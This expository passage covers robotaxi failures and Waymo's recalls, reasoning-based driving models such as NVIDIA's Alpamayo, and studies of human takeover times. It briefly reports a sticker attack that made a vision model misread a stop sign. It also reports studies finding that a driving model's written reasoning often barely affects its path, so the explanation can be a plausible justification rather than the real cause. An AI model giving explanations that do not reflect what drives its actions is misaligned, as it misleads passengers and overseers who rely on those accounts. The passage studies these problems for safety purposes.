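Cummings argued in 2021, before these Waymo incidents, that such failures result from how machine-learning systems learn. She distinguishes bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from sensor data, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations and context to interpret the data and fill in what is missing. People combine the two. When snow covers part of a lane marking, for example, a driver sees the visible parts and infers where the rest must be.

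According to Cummings, a computer-vision model learns mainly from the bottom up. It breaks an image into features such as edges and, after tens of thousands of labelled pictures, associates certain patterns with the word "motorcycle". Other software can then apply the rules for motorcycles. If a motorcycle is lying on its side after a crash, the pattern changes and the model may miss it. Cummings also cites an experiment in which four small stickers on a stop sign caused a model to misclassify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. She calls this weakness brittleness, an inability to adapt outside a narrow set of assumptions.

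Her main point is that deep-learning algorithms detect patterns but have no sense of causality, which people need in order to decide what to do in a novel situation. One of her examples is a driverless shuttle that came up behind an articulated lorry. The lorry driver reversed slowly to get more room and expected the shuttle to back up too, as another driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this and could not drive in reverse, and the two collided. Better detection of the lorry would not have helped unless the system could also interpret why the lorry was reversing and respond.

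Engineers usually respond to these failures by collecting more examples. Cummings accepts that this can fix a particular problem, such as a sign hidden by leaves, but doubts that they can keep doing it, because every new sensor and set of conditions requires more data.

The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. Test results predict performance only in situations like those in the test. A model that misreads one sign in a thousand in dry weather might misread one in ten in heavy snow, and nobody could predict that from its dry-weather score. Companies also cause distribution shift when they expand. When Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, its cars had to deal with ramp closures, traffic breaks and lane closures at much higher speeds than on city streets.

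Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, defines an edge case as whatever the training did not cover. Novelty therefore depends on what the machine has learned, just as it depends on a human driver's experience. A situation does not have to be rare or difficult to be an edge case. An everyday sight in a new city may be one, while a bizarre costume is not if the model has learned to handle people in such costumes.

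Some of Cummings's article is out of date. She wrote that companies had given impressive demonstrations mainly in sunshine and on well-marked roads, and she thought machine learning would be unable to produce even simple alternative plans for the foreseeable future. Waymo now provides more than half a million trips a week across 15 metropolitan areas, so learning from examples has taken these systems further than her account suggested. Developers are also trying to add the reasoning these systems lack by using models that reason in language.

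Her distinction also does not explain every failure. In the school-bus case, people had deliberately built in two rules, and the software chose badly between them. But the flood fits her argument well, because the system recognised the pattern "water on the road" and lacked an adequate model of what the water could do to the car.

### Rare events in a large fleet

A situation that almost no driver ever meets can still be routine for a company with thousands of cars. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unfamiliar situation and a vehicle meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. Together they occur once every 10,000 miles:

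1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 ÷ 10,000

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year will meet about one unfamiliar situation annually, but would have to drive for more than 800 years to expect to meet any particular kind. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week, twice the weekly distance NHTSA gave for Waymo in 2025, will meet about 400 unfamiliar situations every week. If its cars handle 99% of them well, they will still handle about four a week badly.

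The numbers are invented, but they show why a large fleet regularly has strange incidents even if each car rarely does. A large fleet also helps engineers learn from these incidents. It encounters each kind every two and a half weeks on average, so they can collect examples of events too rare for any individual driver to learn from.

The usefulness of this depends on how many kinds of situation there are. Suppose there are 100,000 kinds, each a hundred times rarer. The fleet still has 400 encounters a week, but it learns about each kind far more slowly. If encounters are random, the share of kinds the fleet has not yet encountered after *m* miles is *e* to the power of −*m*/*M*, where *M* is the average distance between encounters with one kind.

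| | 1,000 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between encounters with one kind | 10 million miles | 1 billion miles |
| Encounters of any kind for the fleet | 400 a week | 400 a week |
| Encounters of any kind for one driver | about 1 a year | about 1 a year |
| Kinds the fleet has not met after a year | almost none | about 81% |

In the first world, engineers could see nearly every kind of problem within a year and fix them one by one, while in the second, most of the problems they saw would still be new after several years. Nobody knows which is closer to real traffic, partly because it is unclear what counts as one kind of problem. For example, a coned-off lane by day and the same lane at night with a police car in it could be the same problem for a person but two different problems for a model.

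### One repair after another

Waymo's recalls since late 2025 offer some evidence of how well case-by-case repair works. The company owns its cars, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive.

Waymo recorded the first known school-bus violation on 22 September 2025 and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 1 December, a Waymo in Austin passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the school district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* (2025). Waymo filed a recall nine days later.

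Waymo's freeway incidents began in Phoenix. One car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had better measures for recognising and responding to closures. The San Antonio flood followed on 20 April. Waymo immediately stopped service at times and in places with a high risk of flooding, then recalled 3,791 vehicles while it worked on a permanent remedy. In May it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

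On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo suspended its freeway rides the next day and in June decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was supposed to recognise work zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. Waymo began installing it on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and later extended freeway service to Austin.

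Waymo counted eight more incidents of cars entering closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. In one group of these, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, the day before the traffic break, according to Potter. The company then narrowed its operating conditions to keep cars away from freeway closures. Three days later, on 9 November, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the 11 incidents.

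On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. The DMV said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. It will lift the ban when Waymo demonstrates that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

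Waymo then stopped freeway rides throughout the United States. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for hand signals at intersections. Rivers reports that each covered 4,488 vehicles. Waymo had already finished the hand-signal update on 6 November, but at the end of the month it had no permanent remedy for closed lanes, so its cars stayed off freeways.

The school-bus repair is also in question. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the reported violations had occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although police do not cite every violation. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis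 are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to identify the causes of the later incidents. If those causes differ from the fault that Waymo corrected in 2025, the correction may have worked as intended while the cars kept passing school buses for other reasons.

In June, after the work-zone recall, Koopman had criticised this pattern in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, arguing that Waymo kept operating after quick fixes for floods, school buses and work zones, and that further incidents followed each time. He thinks temporary operating restrictions are hard to get right because the company has to track hazards as they arise. A map can exclude planned closures, but somebody has to report a closure that a road crew has just set up, or a street that began to flood ten minutes ago, before the map can exclude it.

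Koopman also notes that the recalls came only after prominent news stories, though he admits this does not prove the publicity caused them. He asks whether a switch to end-to-end machine learning has made faults harder to correct, but the filings do not show whether it has.

The rate of incidents per car may have fallen a little after the June repair. Waymo listed 13 work-zone events over 38 days in April and May, and 11 closed-lane incidents over 40 days in October and November. By then the recalled fleet was about 16% larger and freeway service had reached more cities. To measure the improvement properly, we would need to know how many closures the cars encountered in each period and how many they handled correctly.

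Still, the repairs clearly did not generalise well enough. Each corrected a recognisable fault, but the cars kept failing in situations that most people would describe the same way. A person who understands why a lane is closed can also handle a different arrangement of cones. Waymo's engineers had to learn from further incidents which situations their repairs covered.

### Fewer crashes and unfamiliar failures

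Even so, Waymo claims to have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Potter. In late 2025, the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians.

To make these comparisons, Waymo divides the number of crashes of a given severity by the miles its cars have driven without a human driver. It then compares this rate with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas. The human estimate relies mostly on police reports, so researchers have to correct for unreported crashes. They also have to compare similar roads, since a mile of quiet motorway is safer than a mile of busy city streets. These choices affect the percentages, but only very large errors could erase a difference of 80% or more.

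Outside evidence also supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's figure of 68% fewer crashes per mile is lower than Waymo's percentages but covers a different set of crashes. NPR reports that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had put many more cars on the road.

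There is less evidence on deaths. The United States has a little over one traffic death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet with a few hundred million miles has not driven far enough for a precise comparison of death rates.

Even so, an average over all miles can hide poor performance in unfamiliar situations, where the driver has to work out what to do. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 98 in ordinary traffic and two in unfamiliar situations. An ADS doesn't drink, text or fall asleep, so it might have only ten in ordinary traffic. If it also had ten in unfamiliar situations, it would crash 80% less often overall but five times as often in those situations. These figures are invented too, but the published percentages don't rule out such a pattern.

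Crash statistics leave out many of the failures. The 11 autumn incursions may have put road workers at risk, but they count as zero crashes, and the data don't show whether workers avoided harm only because they happened to be standing elsewhere. A crash rate also doesn't show how closely the failures are related. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may well read it correctly, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. This may be why seven of them entered closed lanes on a single day.

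Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, drive into floods and end up on the wrong side of cones. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people pass school buses before it decided on the 2025 recall, and the company told Fox Business that its updated cars did better than human drivers. The June filing doesn't include a human rate for closed freeway lanes. Waymo's cars failed in situations that many drivers handle by slowing down and thinking about what the cones are for, but without that rate we can't tell how much more often the cars failed than people do.

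## Can driving models that reason in language do without human help?

If a car could work out what a row of cones is for, nobody would need to be ready to take over. Cummings doubted in 2021 that machine learning would give cars this ability. Since then, developers have built driving models that generate a line of written reasoning along with a path. These models choose somewhat better paths in rare situations, but there is little evidence so far that they can replace a person who is ready to take over.

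### Common sense written by hand

An earlier approach was to write the reasoning as rules. In *AUTO-DISCERN*, Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues (2021) used machine learning for perception and 35 common-sense rules, with defaults and exceptions, for driving decisions. Under one rule, the car moves to the left lane if something other than a vehicle blocks its own lane and the left lane is clear.

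The program works backwards from a goal. To test whether the car should change lanes, it finds a rule with that conclusion, checks each condition against a list of facts about the scene, and then looks for exceptions. An engineer can read the steps afterwards as a proof. Rules can also correct some mistakes in perception. If the camera software reads a 35 mph sign as 85, for example, a rule about reasonable city speeds can override it.

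This is still rule-based performance in Rasmussen's sense, because the people who wrote the rules did the reasoning in advance. The lane-change rule might get a car past the fallen tree, but only because somebody had thought of obstacles in the road.

Kothawade and colleagues claim that their system's decisions will always be correct if the rules and the description of the scene are correct, but those conditions are hard to meet. In their timing test, which used street scenes that people had labelled by hand, a decision took up to 873 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 12 metres. A faster computer would shorten the delay but wouldn't supply a missing rule.

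### From camera images to a path

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text and a path for the car. Its language model has learned from huge amounts of text and images, so developers hope it already contains much of the common sense that earlier researchers tried to list. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one such model in detail. It works in four steps:

1. Two front cameras supply images, and the car supplies a record of its recent movement.
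2. An encoder converts each image into about 160 tokens, the units that a language model processes.
3. The language model generates about 40 tokens of text, which name a driving decision and its causes. For example, the car should move to the right because barriers block the left of its lane.
4. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in a few steps into a path of 64 points, which covers the next 6.4 seconds.

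We can write steps 3 and 4 as a product of two probabilities:

P(text, path | images) = P(text | images) × P(path | text, images)

The images appear in both factors, so the path can depend on the text, but it can also follow directly from the images regardless of the text.

### Imitation, then reward

NVIDIA first trained the model to predict the paths that vehicles took in recorded drives. It then used 700,000 video clips with written reasoning to teach the model to produce both reasoning and a path. Larger AI models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the reasoning for these clips, and people wrote or checked the rest. The reasoning could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before each decision, to avoid attributing a car's braking to, for example, a pedestrian who appeared later in the clip.

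A model trained only by imitation may describe objects that aren't there, or state one manoeuvre and carry out another. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers for the same scene, a reward function scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The reward has three parts. A large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5, a simple program checks whether the planned path matches the text, and the planned path loses points for collisions, jerky movement and distance from the recorded path.

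When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its written explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the score for agreement between the explanations and the driving path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Rewarding agreement as well raised that score to 0.85.

The decisions in the labels come from a fixed list. The list includes briefly crossing a lane line to get round a blockage, so it covers the fallen tree. It has no entry for reversing to give a lorry more room, or for asking someone what is going on. The program that checks agreement also gives no credit for a plan it cannot match to a known decision. This may make the model less likely to produce an unusual plan in the situations that need one.

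### Large teachers and small drivers

Larger models tend to drive better. In NVIDIA's tests, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) had an 11% lower path error than one with 0.5 billion. But larger models take longer to compute a path, and a car needs a new one about every tenth of a second.

Developers therefore pair a slow model with a fast one. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, the version released in January 2026, combines an 8.2-billion-parameter language model with a 2.3-billion-parameter action expert. In the Alpamayo-R1 tests, the action expert produced a path in about 9 milliseconds, while a language model that generated the path token by token took 222 milliseconds.

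According to IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), the Alpamayo models are meant to act as teachers rather than run directly in vehicles. Developers train a smaller model to reproduce the large model's outputs, then install the smaller one in the car. Test results for the large model therefore don't measure how well the car will drive with the smaller one.

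### Modest gains on hard cases

NVIDIA tested how much reasoning helps by comparing two versions of a model with 0.5 billion parameters, one that generated reasoning and a path and one that generated only a path. On difficult recorded scenes, reasoning reduced the average path error over six seconds from 0.994 to 0.868 metres, which NVIDIA reports as a 12% improvement. The improvement was 4.8% on more ordinary scenes, as we would expect if reasoning helps most in situations where learned driving patterns fail.

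NVIDIA also let the models drive in 75 difficult simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each. With reasoning, the car left the road in 11% of runs, compared with 17% without it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference within the margin of error. If we count only the encounters that were the car's fault, the average distance between incidents hardly changed, at 0.86 km without reasoning and 0.87 km with it. The other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

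A test car drove through city streets without human intervention. In NVIDIA's example from these drives, the car stops at a red light and then turns, which requires the model to apply only a familiar rule.

The strongest successor is Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters and takes images from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA reports a path error of 0.911 metres on 1,434 challenging samples, which is not comparable with the 0.868 metres for Alpamayo-R1 because the test scenes were different. Developers can again compress the model into smaller ones for the car, according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*. In November 2026 NVIDIA presented Alpamayo 2 Edge, with a 48.9% improvement in closed-loop driving according to Leiphone's *英伟达博客发声*. Closed-loop results are more relevant than path error because the model's decisions affect what happens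 next in the test, but a percentage improvement doesn't show how often the model still fails.

### Rare scenes from Waymo's logs

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a test published by Waymo and made up entirely of unusual driving situations. Its 4,021 scenes include roadworks, animals on the road and emergency vehicles blocking a lane. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, the researchers' software flagged about 6,900 miles as unusual, and human reviewers kept about 30% of these, or roughly 0.03% of the total.

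There is often more than one good way to deal with such a scene, so trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model gets a path's full rating if it stays close enough to that path. If it strays further, its score falls steeply:

score = rating × 0.1^(*r* − 1), for *r* greater than 1

Here *r* is the distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance. At city speeds, the permitted sideways distance after three seconds is 1 metre, so a model that is 1.3 metres to the side of a path rated 10 scores about 5. The lowest possible score is 4, even for a model that turns right when all three rated paths turn left.

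| Model | Generates written reasoning? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.779 |
| HMVLM | Yes | 7.736 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.717 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.556 |
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 |

A reasoning model came first, but another scored about the same as Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight model that uses no language. The models also had different training data, so the ranking can't show how much the reasoning contributed. Poutine had a further advantage because its training used the test's scoring method as the reward.

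The paper also partly shows how Waymo uses language models. Waymo's researchers built EMMA, which uses Google's Gemini model to plan, detect objects and understand the road. For the new test, they trained a much simpler version on the published scenes alone, without written reasoning. They also used Gemini to search Waymo's logs for rare objects. These are research models and tools, so they don't show what part a language model plays in the robotaxis, or whether one was involved when the cars entered closed lanes in 2026.

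### Does the written reasoning steer the car?

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that reason in language, warns that some of them produce the text and the path from the same visual features. The text may then be a plausible justification that had no influence on the path, but a passenger who reads that the car is moving right to avoid barriers will assume that this is why it is moving right.

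Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the models' reasoning text while leaving the images unchanged, to test whether the text affects the driving path. When they changed the decision, for example from left to right, Alpamayo-1.5's path moved by 0.64 metres more on average than when they only reworded the text. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, so changing the decision had about a fifth of that effect. Removing the text generally affected two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, more than changing its meaning did.

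*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link. It gave models contradictory reasons for the same scene, such as to brake hard or to accelerate, and found no measurable effect on Alpamayo-1.5. The two studies disagree about whether the text has a small effect or none, but both found that other inputs matter far more.

A small effect isn't necessarily a fault. If the cameras show a pedestrian and someone edits the text to say there isn't one, the path should follow the cameras. A mismatch between the text and the path is harder to defend when nobody has edited the text. In 155 scenes, Alpamayo-1.5 generated text stating that the car would move left or right, but the path ended on the stated side in only 71. This measure may be too strict, because a car that moves right around a lorry and then returns to its lane can end up to the left of its starting point if the road bends. Even so,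 a passenger who used the text to predict which side the car would end up on would have done no better than chance.

In one dataset, AutoVLA's path ended on the side its text stated in 187 of 202 scenes, but changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. The agreement therefore doesn't prove that the text caused the path, because both may follow from the images.

NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 with a reward for agreement between its reasoning and its driving. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) think such a reward is necessary but not enough. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, they compared two Alpamayo versions on 200 scenes and found that reinforcement learning often improved the path even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The team, which includes a researcher at NVIDIA, then trained a separate model to check whether the text fits the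 images and whether each step follows from the last. When they used its scores as a reward, their driving model became 1.6 times as responsive to artificially created rare situations as a leading model.

They illustrate their aim with a fallen tree. The car should change lanes to get round it, but continue straight on if an image editor removes the tree. A solid centre line would test reasoning better, because the line in their example is dashed and an ordinary overtaking rule would be enough.

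### Is there time to reason?

NVIDIA's reply to this doubt is fairly convincing for short reasoning. Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds to produce its text and path, compared with 29 for a path alone. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 2 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds.

But that time is only enough for about 40 tokens. At the same rate, 1,000 tokens would take 1.75 seconds, and the car would travel almost 50 metres in that time. An automated car could stop first, as the driver at the fallen tree did, and then reason for longer. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests using reasoning only in ambiguous or safety-critical scenes, but the car would then need to recognise that a scene is unusual, which current systems do poorly.

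Computing power is another limit. NVIDIA measured the 99 milliseconds on an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation graphics card. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents larger models as a foundation for models that fit the car's computer. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* warns that a faster model built this way may keep the better driving but lose the connection between its reasoning and its actions.

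### Can the model detect its own mistakes?

A model can reliably signal when it needs help only if its confidence is well calibrated. If it reports 90% confidence in each of 100 scenes, it should be right in about 90 of them.

The usual measure of path error doesn't test whether these models can do without human help. NVIDIA's figures of 0.868 and 0.911 metres come from generating six paths and counting only the one closest to the recorded path. A car on the road has no recorded path to compare with and has to choose one of the six. In a separate NVIDIA test, the path that the model rated most likely had an average error of 1.92 metres, even after reinforcement learning had reduced it.

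Fluent text can also hide a mistake. Before reinforcement learning, Alpamayo-R1 described a construction site as smooth traffic on a wet road and left out the barriers. Nothing in this description would have prompted a request for help. After further training, the model mentioned the barriers and the need to move around them, but we don't know which other objects it would leave out.

Developers reply that written reasoning at least gives other software something to check. Kothawade and colleagues proposed using their rules in a similar way, to cross-check a learned system's decisions. Such a check could catch a path that accelerates when the text calls for a stop, but if the text and the path agreed, it would not catch the missing barriers unless it had its own way of detecting them.

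### Is a published rare scene still novel?

A rare scene stops being novel for a model once the model has trained on it. Waymo published 2,037 of its rare scenes for training and 479 for validation, and other researchers have begun to use them. For example, *HERMES* (2026) adds labels to both sets to build a new driving model. Training on rare scenes may well make cars safer, but it makes later results harder to interpret, because a high score could mean either that the model reasons well or that it has learned what to do in scenes like these.

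Waymo withholds the ratings and the final seconds of the 1,505 test scenes so that a model cannot memorise the answers. Some of these scenes also come from cities that do not appear in the training set. But Waymo used the same categories to find all the scenes, so a model can still learn typical responses to roadworks or loose animals. Scenes from new cities make the test harder but may still pose familiar problems.

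The tests also leave out some of the knowledge a driver needs. On LingoQA, a test of questions about driving scenes, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason scored 66.2%, ahead of 59.6% for GPT-4V, an older general model. Sohn, Reis and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework for a Capability-driven Evaluation of Scenario Understanding* that most such datasets test whether a model can identify what is in a scene. Few test whether it understands how things behave physically, the knowledge that was missing in the San Antonio flood.

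General AI models improved sharply on unfamiliar puzzles in 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, the best verified score on the standard set-up rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. This weakens the claim that machines cannot reason about situations they were not trained for. But the games wait for the player's next move, and a wrong move hurts nobody. A driving model has to interpret moving traffic through cameras, using the computer in the car. If it cannot find a safe plan before the car reaches the hazard, the car has to stop or a person has to take over.

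## How quickly and how well do drivers take over?

When an ADS issues a takeover request, the driver may be reading. She has to notice the request, look up, put down what she is holding, find the wheel and pedals, and start driving. Researchers have timed these steps in more than a hundred experiments. On average, drivers make their first control input within about three seconds, but some take several times as long, and those who respond quickly don't always manoeuvre safely.

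### A takeover in the laboratory

Most of these experiments take place in driving simulators. The main reason is that simulators can reproduce situations too risky to test on the road (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021, *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*).

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical set-up. A participant sits in a simulated car that drives itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. The researchers have told her what the system can and cannot do. While the car drives, she works on an n-back task, comparing each item in a series with the one a fixed number of places earlier. The task occupies her memory, and researchers can make it equally demanding for everyone.

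Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation starts, the system issues a takeover request because a crash is blocking the road ahead. The driver's time budget, the time from the request until the car reaches the hazard or the system's limit, is seven seconds at the car's current speed. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 194 metres in that time. She has been told to drop her non-driving task immediately and resume driving.

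The experiment combines three traffic densities with three versions of the task, and each participant goes through all nine combinations. Because the timing is random, she can't predict exactly when the request will come, but she knows it will be soon. By the ninth run, she also has a good idea of what she will see when she looks up.

### From the request to the first input

Suppose the driver looks away from her task after 0.6 seconds and sees the road after 0.9. She has a hand on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, glances in the side mirror after 1.9, begins to steer after 2.5 and finishes changing lanes after 6. These times are invented, but researchers measure each step, using terms such as "eyes on road", "hands on wheel" and "lane-changing time".

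Takeover time is how long the driver takes to make her first deliberate input, here 2.5 seconds. Researchers prefer it to hands-on time because a driver may grab the wheel by reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites evidence that the time people need to get physically ready changes little between situations. Differences in how long they take to start steering or braking should therefore reflect their decisions more than their physical readiness.

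Studies differ in what they count as deliberate steering or braking. The most common threshold is a 2-degree turn of the steering wheel or 10% of the brake pedal's travel. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and found ten different endpoints, with steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees. If our participant steers gently, she might pass the lowest threshold after 2.3 seconds and the highest after 3.3, so one study would record the same takeover as a second slower than another would.

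In 30 of the 71 papers, researchers timed how long the driver took to switch off the automation, which drivers can sometimes do with a button before they steer or brake. Researchers also define terms differently. One team used "reaction time" for the time to the first manoeuvre, and another used it for the time until the driver's hands were on the wheel. A reader who compares two averages without checking the definitions may therefore be comparing different events.

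### What counts as a good takeover?

Collisions are the clearest sign of failure, but only seven of the papers counted them. Many takeover studies have about 20 participants, so one crash more or less can change the result considerably. Researchers therefore also measure how close the driver came to a crash and how smoothly she drove:

- **Time to collision** is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. A car that is 50 metres from a stationary lorry and travelling at 90 km/h has two seconds. Researchers usually report the lowest value during the takeover.
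- **Maximum acceleration**, which includes braking and sideways acceleration, shows how close the tyres came to losing their grip.
- **Variation in lane position** shows how much the car wandered from side to side.
- **Steering reversals** are occasions when the driver turned the wheel one way and then back. Frequent reversals suggest that she was correcting her own steering.

These measures can conflict. A driver who brakes as hard as she can will stay further from the crash than one who slows gently and changes lanes, but she may be hit from behind. According to Liang and colleagues, one research team treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, while another objected that drivers often achieve it through abrupt, uncomfortable braking.

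There is no agreed standard for a successful takeover. Shi (2024), in *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, avoids the term "takeover performance" because judging a takeover successful requires first defining success. Without a shared standard, it is hard to say whether drivers in one experiment took over better than those in another. Results on speed are easier to combine because they at least share a unit.

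### An average of 2.7 seconds

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest comparison of takeover times. It combined 129 studies, almost all published from 2015 to 2018, with a total of 4,556 participants. In every study, participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals before they took over from automation at Level 2 or higher. Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments that gave drivers two prompts at different moments, such as an obstacle that came into view three seconds before the takeover request, because it was unclear which prompt the drivers had responded to.

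The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. The mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers' times vary more widely than this, because each of the 520 values is already an average.

To find out what causes these differences, Zhang and colleagues analysed the studies in three ways. One was a within-study analysis, which compared pairs of conditions from the same experiment, such as drivers with and without a phone. It provides the best evidence of cause and effect because the rest of the experiment stayed the same, but each comparison relies on only 4 to 17 studies.

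A between-study analysis compared all the average takeover times to find features associated with longer or shorter ones. It covers far more data but can be misleading. For example, drivers appeared to take over sooner when their decision was more complicated, probably because experimenters tend to put complicated decisions in urgent situations.

The third analysis was a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effects of several features at once and allows for the fact that some studies produce longer times than others for unrecorded reasons. In simplified form:

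ln(*T*) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + study effect + error

*T* is the average takeover time, each *x* is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and each *b* is the size of that feature's effect. Because the model predicts the logarithm of the time, each feature multiplies the time by a fixed factor. For a handheld device, *b* is 0.231, and *e* to the power of 0.231 is 1.26, so the device makes the predicted time 26% longer.

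The baseline in the table below is a driver at Level 3 or higher who is doing a visual task without holding anything. She hears an alert in an urgent situation, with no other road users to consider. Each other row changes one of these conditions.

| Condition | Predicted average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 s |
| Level 2 system | 1.62 s |
| Vibration added to the sound | 1.80 s |
| No visual task | 1.95 s |
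| Other road users to consider | 2.58 s |
| No audible alert | 2.66 s |
| Handheld device | 2.71 s |
| Medium urgency | 2.75 s |
| Low urgency | 3.43 s |

Multiplying the baseline by three factors gives a predicted average takeover time of about 5.2 seconds for a driver holding a phone in traffic, with little urgency. These differences are all in the expected direction, but they show that the 2.72-second average depends on which experiments were included. It would be different if researchers had studied more drivers using phones or fewer emergencies.

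Age made no consistent difference, even in experiments that compared people aged about 20 with people aged about 70. Older people have slower reflexes in simple tests, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers compensate by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in other tasks.

### Putting down the phone

In comparisons within the same experiment, drivers with a handheld device took over 1.33 seconds later. A visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29 seconds. Much of the delay seems to be physical, since moving the arms from a device to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the alert. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers who may have to take over urgently should not use handheld devices, and they think a mounted display could be safer.

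Shi and Bengler (2022) reached a similar result for Level 3 alone in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*. They express effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Having to put something away increased takeover time by 0.63 standard deviations, and a visual task increased it by 0.33 compared with a non-visual one. If individual times had a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, these increases would be about 0.9 and 0.5 seconds.

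They also found that drivers doing another task took over 0.66 standard deviations more slowly than those only monitoring the road. Experiments with drivers who have nothing else to do will therefore underestimate takeover times at Level 3, where people use the automation largely so they can do something else.

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, Weaver and DeLucia (2020) combined 51 experiments on the speed and quality of takeovers. They found that other tasks made takeovers worse, particularly tasks that placed the same demands on the driver as driving does. Reading, for example, occupies the eyes, which the driver also needs to watch the road.

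This seems to conflict with another of Shi and Bengler's results, that people take over slightly faster from tasks that resemble driving. Tetris resembles driving more than listening to music does, because players watch moving shapes and respond by hand. But a driver can watch the road before the request if she is listening to music, and can't if she is playing Tetris. Similarity may help her once she starts to switch tasks, but similar tasks also tend to keep her from preparing for the switch. The benefit is small, about 0.1 standard deviations, so it is a weak reason to let drivers play Tetris.

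### Alerts and practice

Drivers who received a takeover request responded 0.58 seconds sooner than drivers who had to notice the problem themselves. A sound or vibration works better than a light alone, which someone looking at a screen can easily miss. The difference was 1.41 seconds in direct comparisons, but five or fewer studies tested each kind of alert. In the mixed-effects model, the benefit of sound was smaller, at about half a second.

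Further refinements have achieved little so far. Alerts that show where the hazard is did not reduce the average takeover time, though Zhang and colleagues note that they might still improve what the driver does next. Weaver and DeLucia also examined takeover quality and found no effect from the kinds of information experimenters gave drivers during a takeover. Better displays may still help, but designers can't assume that adding an arrow or message will improve takeovers.

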